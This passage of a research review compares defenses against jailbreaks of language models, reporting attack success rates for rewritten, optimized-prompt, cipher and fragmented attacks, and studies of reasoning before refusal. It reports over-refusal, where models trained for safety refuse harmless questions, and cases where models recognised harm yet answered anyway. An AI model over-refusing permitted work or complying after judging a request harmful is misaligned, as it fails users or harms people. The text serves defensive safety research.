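Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, tried a much smaller intervention, training models to state the intent behind each request before responding. They took 100 disguised harmful requests and had another model, DeepSeek-V3, use the plain version of each to explain its harmful intent, and also write a safe response. They added about 500 harmless requests in the same format, or 1,000 for GPT-4.1 mini.

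They compared this with five other defenses. The two most relevant here are further training on refusals of plain harmful requests and a prompt asking an unmodified model to analyze intent. In the table, "rewriting" means another language model revised the request repeatedly, and "optimized prompt" means an attack refined its prompt over up to 200 tries. An attack counts as successful only if the response scores 10 out of 10 for harmfulness.

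| Model and attack | No defense | More refusal training | Prompted to analyze intent | Trained to state intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewriting | 88% | 98% | 32% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, optimized prompt | 90% | 92% | 17% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, rewriting | 99% | 100% | 89% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, optimized prompt | 99% | 94% | 92% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, rewriting | 98% | 96% | 60% | 40% |
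| GPT-4.1 mini, optimized prompt | 63% | 48% | 48% | 0% |

The strict standard leaves out some partly harmful answers. When Llama was prompted to analyze intent, rewriting attacks succeeded 32% of the time, but the average harmfulness score of its answers was still 7.0. Training it to state intent lowered the average to 3.8.

This training also reduced over-refusal on XSTest for Llama and GPT-4.1 mini, while more refusal training increased it substantially. When given a harmless question about how to "smash" an exam, the model trained to state intent interpreted "smash" correctly as doing well. This is some evidence that the training improved the models' judgment and didn't just make them more cautious.

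### Better understanding, a better connection or new examples?

Training a model to reason could help it recognize more harmful requests, or it could make the model more reliably refuse those it already recognizes as harmful. The training might also help only because its data contains new examples of disguised requests paired with refusals, in which case the reasoning adds little.

Yeo and colleagues partly tested this by varying the number of disguised harmful requests in Llama's training from 0 to 100 while keeping the 500 harmless ones. Without any disguised harmful requests, the model learned to state intent but remained highly vulnerable, so writing down an intent was not sufficient on its own. About 60 were enough for strong protection. However, the refusal training they used for comparison contained no disguised requests, so the experiment cannot show whether those 60 examples would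 have worked without the statements of intent.

They also gave models without this training rewritten requests that had previously succeeded, this time with the intent stated. The requests succeeded far less often on Llama and almost never on GPT-4.1 mini, but the drop was much smaller for Qwen. Llama and GPT-4.1 mini could therefore refuse once the prompt stated the intent plainly. They probably also had much of the ability to infer that intent, since about 100 examples were enough to bring it out. This looks more like a generalization failure than a capability failure, although stating a harmful intent could also have made the models more cautious in general.

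Wang and colleagues had found that a model could sometimes refuse unfamiliar attacks if it answered many times. They then compared training methods more directly, using the same set of plain harmful requests to train one model on direct refusals and others on refusals preceded by reasoning. None of the training requests used the disguises in the tests, so the advantage of reasoning could not have come from seeing those disguises in training. The table shows attack success rates for models with 8 billion parameters.

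| Training on plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks from the internet | Cipher attack |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusals | 31.5% | 50.0% |
| Reasoning, then refusal | 30.0% | 2.5% |
| The same, with self-assessment and a safety score | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| The same, with the refusal based on the score | 4.5% | 0.5% |

Reasoning alone almost eliminated the cipher attack but barely affected the jailbreaks from the internet. Two responses, both clear cases of informed compliance, suggest why. Asked to help plan a violent protest, one model identified the request as harmful in its reasoning and then answered it. Another gave its own draft the worst possible safety score, 0.0, and still produced the harmful answer. The last addition to the training instructed the model to base its response on the score, which reduced the attack success rate from 11.0% to 4.5%. This seems to have worked by tying refusal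 more closely to the model's judgment.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added guidance to the prompt about invented roles and scenarios, which many of the rewritten requests relied on. The attack success rate fell from 68% to 14% against the 8-billion-parameter model trained to reason, but stayed at 96% against the model trained on direct refusals. The guidance helped only the model that had learned to use it, much as RICH would predict.

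Methods other than reasoning can also make this connection. Two methods that change a model's internal representations reduced the success rate of persuasion attacks on Llama 3 8B to 4% and 2%, compared with 26% for the reasoning method. HARC also strengthened the link between harm and refusal without written reasoning. Wang and colleagues measured helpfulness mainly with coding, mathematics and tool-use tasks, which would not show whether a model refused too many sensitive but harmless questions.

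A fuller experiment would train four versions of one model, varying whether the training data includes disguised requests and whether the model reasons before refusing. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* shows how to build the version with disguised requests and no added reasoning. It pairs 100 harmful requests with jailbreak versions and trains the model to give each disguised request the refusal it gives the plain one. Testing all four versions on disguised harmless requests would show whether they had learned to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones or only to refuse more often. Asking each model separately whether the disguised requests are harmful would show whether it had become better at recognizing harm.

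### What newer models do with their reasoning

Even if a model writes at length about safety, this may not affect its decision. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. A probe predicted whether each model would eventually refuse or comply from its activations at the first token of its reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. A classifier given only the word at that position did little better than chance.

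The probe may have detected features of the request that make refusal likely, so it does not prove that the model had already decided. A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers cut off the reasoning at different points and generated eight final responses from each. For each set of eight, they calculated 4q(1 − q), where q is the proportion of refusals. The result is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. Eight tosses of a fair coin would give an average of 0.875. After a fifth of the reasoning, the average was below 0.2, which is roughly what a 95% to 5% split would give. Later reasoning rarely changed the outcome, though the first fifth may still have mattered.

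Ri and colleagues also compared responses with and without reasoning, and found that no model became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones when it reasoned. At least 70% of requests kept the same majority outcome. Where the outcome changed, three models complied more with both kinds of request, while gpt-oss-20b refused more of both.

Training the models to reason about safety produced a similar trade-off. The researchers tested six such methods, and none improved both the attack success rate and over-refusal on any of the four models. On Qwen3 8B, one method reduced the attack success rate from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised over-refusal from 6.0% to 44.6%. These results cast doubt on claims that a model has better judgment when the only evidence is a lower attack success rate. They don't directly contradict Yeo and colleagues, who used a different method and measured over-refusal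 on a different set of requests.

*RAPO* (2026), which introduces one of the six methods, found that models devoted a larger share of their reasoning to safety when they refused than when a jailbreak succeeded, and that this share shrank as attacks became more complex. Complex attacks may distract a model from judging harm, but a model about to refuse will naturally write more about safety anyway. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) changed the reasoning rather than just observing it. In models that take images as well as text, steering the first reasoning steps toward safety greatly reduced attack success, while cutting the reasoning short was largely ineffective. This fits the finding that the outcome is usually settled early.

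Reasoning models are not always safer than similar models that answer directly. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports a safety score of 75.0% for a 7-billion-parameter Pangu model that reasons, compared with 99.8% for its counterpart that does not. These are separate models, so the difference may come from their training.

Extra reasoning has helped most when the model had to infer that a request was harmful. Fu and colleagues split harmful requests into fragments and varied the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b. Averaged over texts of different lengths, the model's share of safe responses rose from 27.0% at low effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high, with larger gains for fragments that required more inference. Without any surrounding text, the share rose from 72% at low effort to 91% at medium, but only to 92% at high.

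These results may differ from those of Ri and colleagues because most of their requests stated the harmful goal more directly, which left less for further reasoning to uncover. If so, some failures at low reasoning effort are capability failures that more computation can fix. Greater caution could still explain part of the improvement, because reasoning also made gpt-oss-20b refuse more harmless requests.
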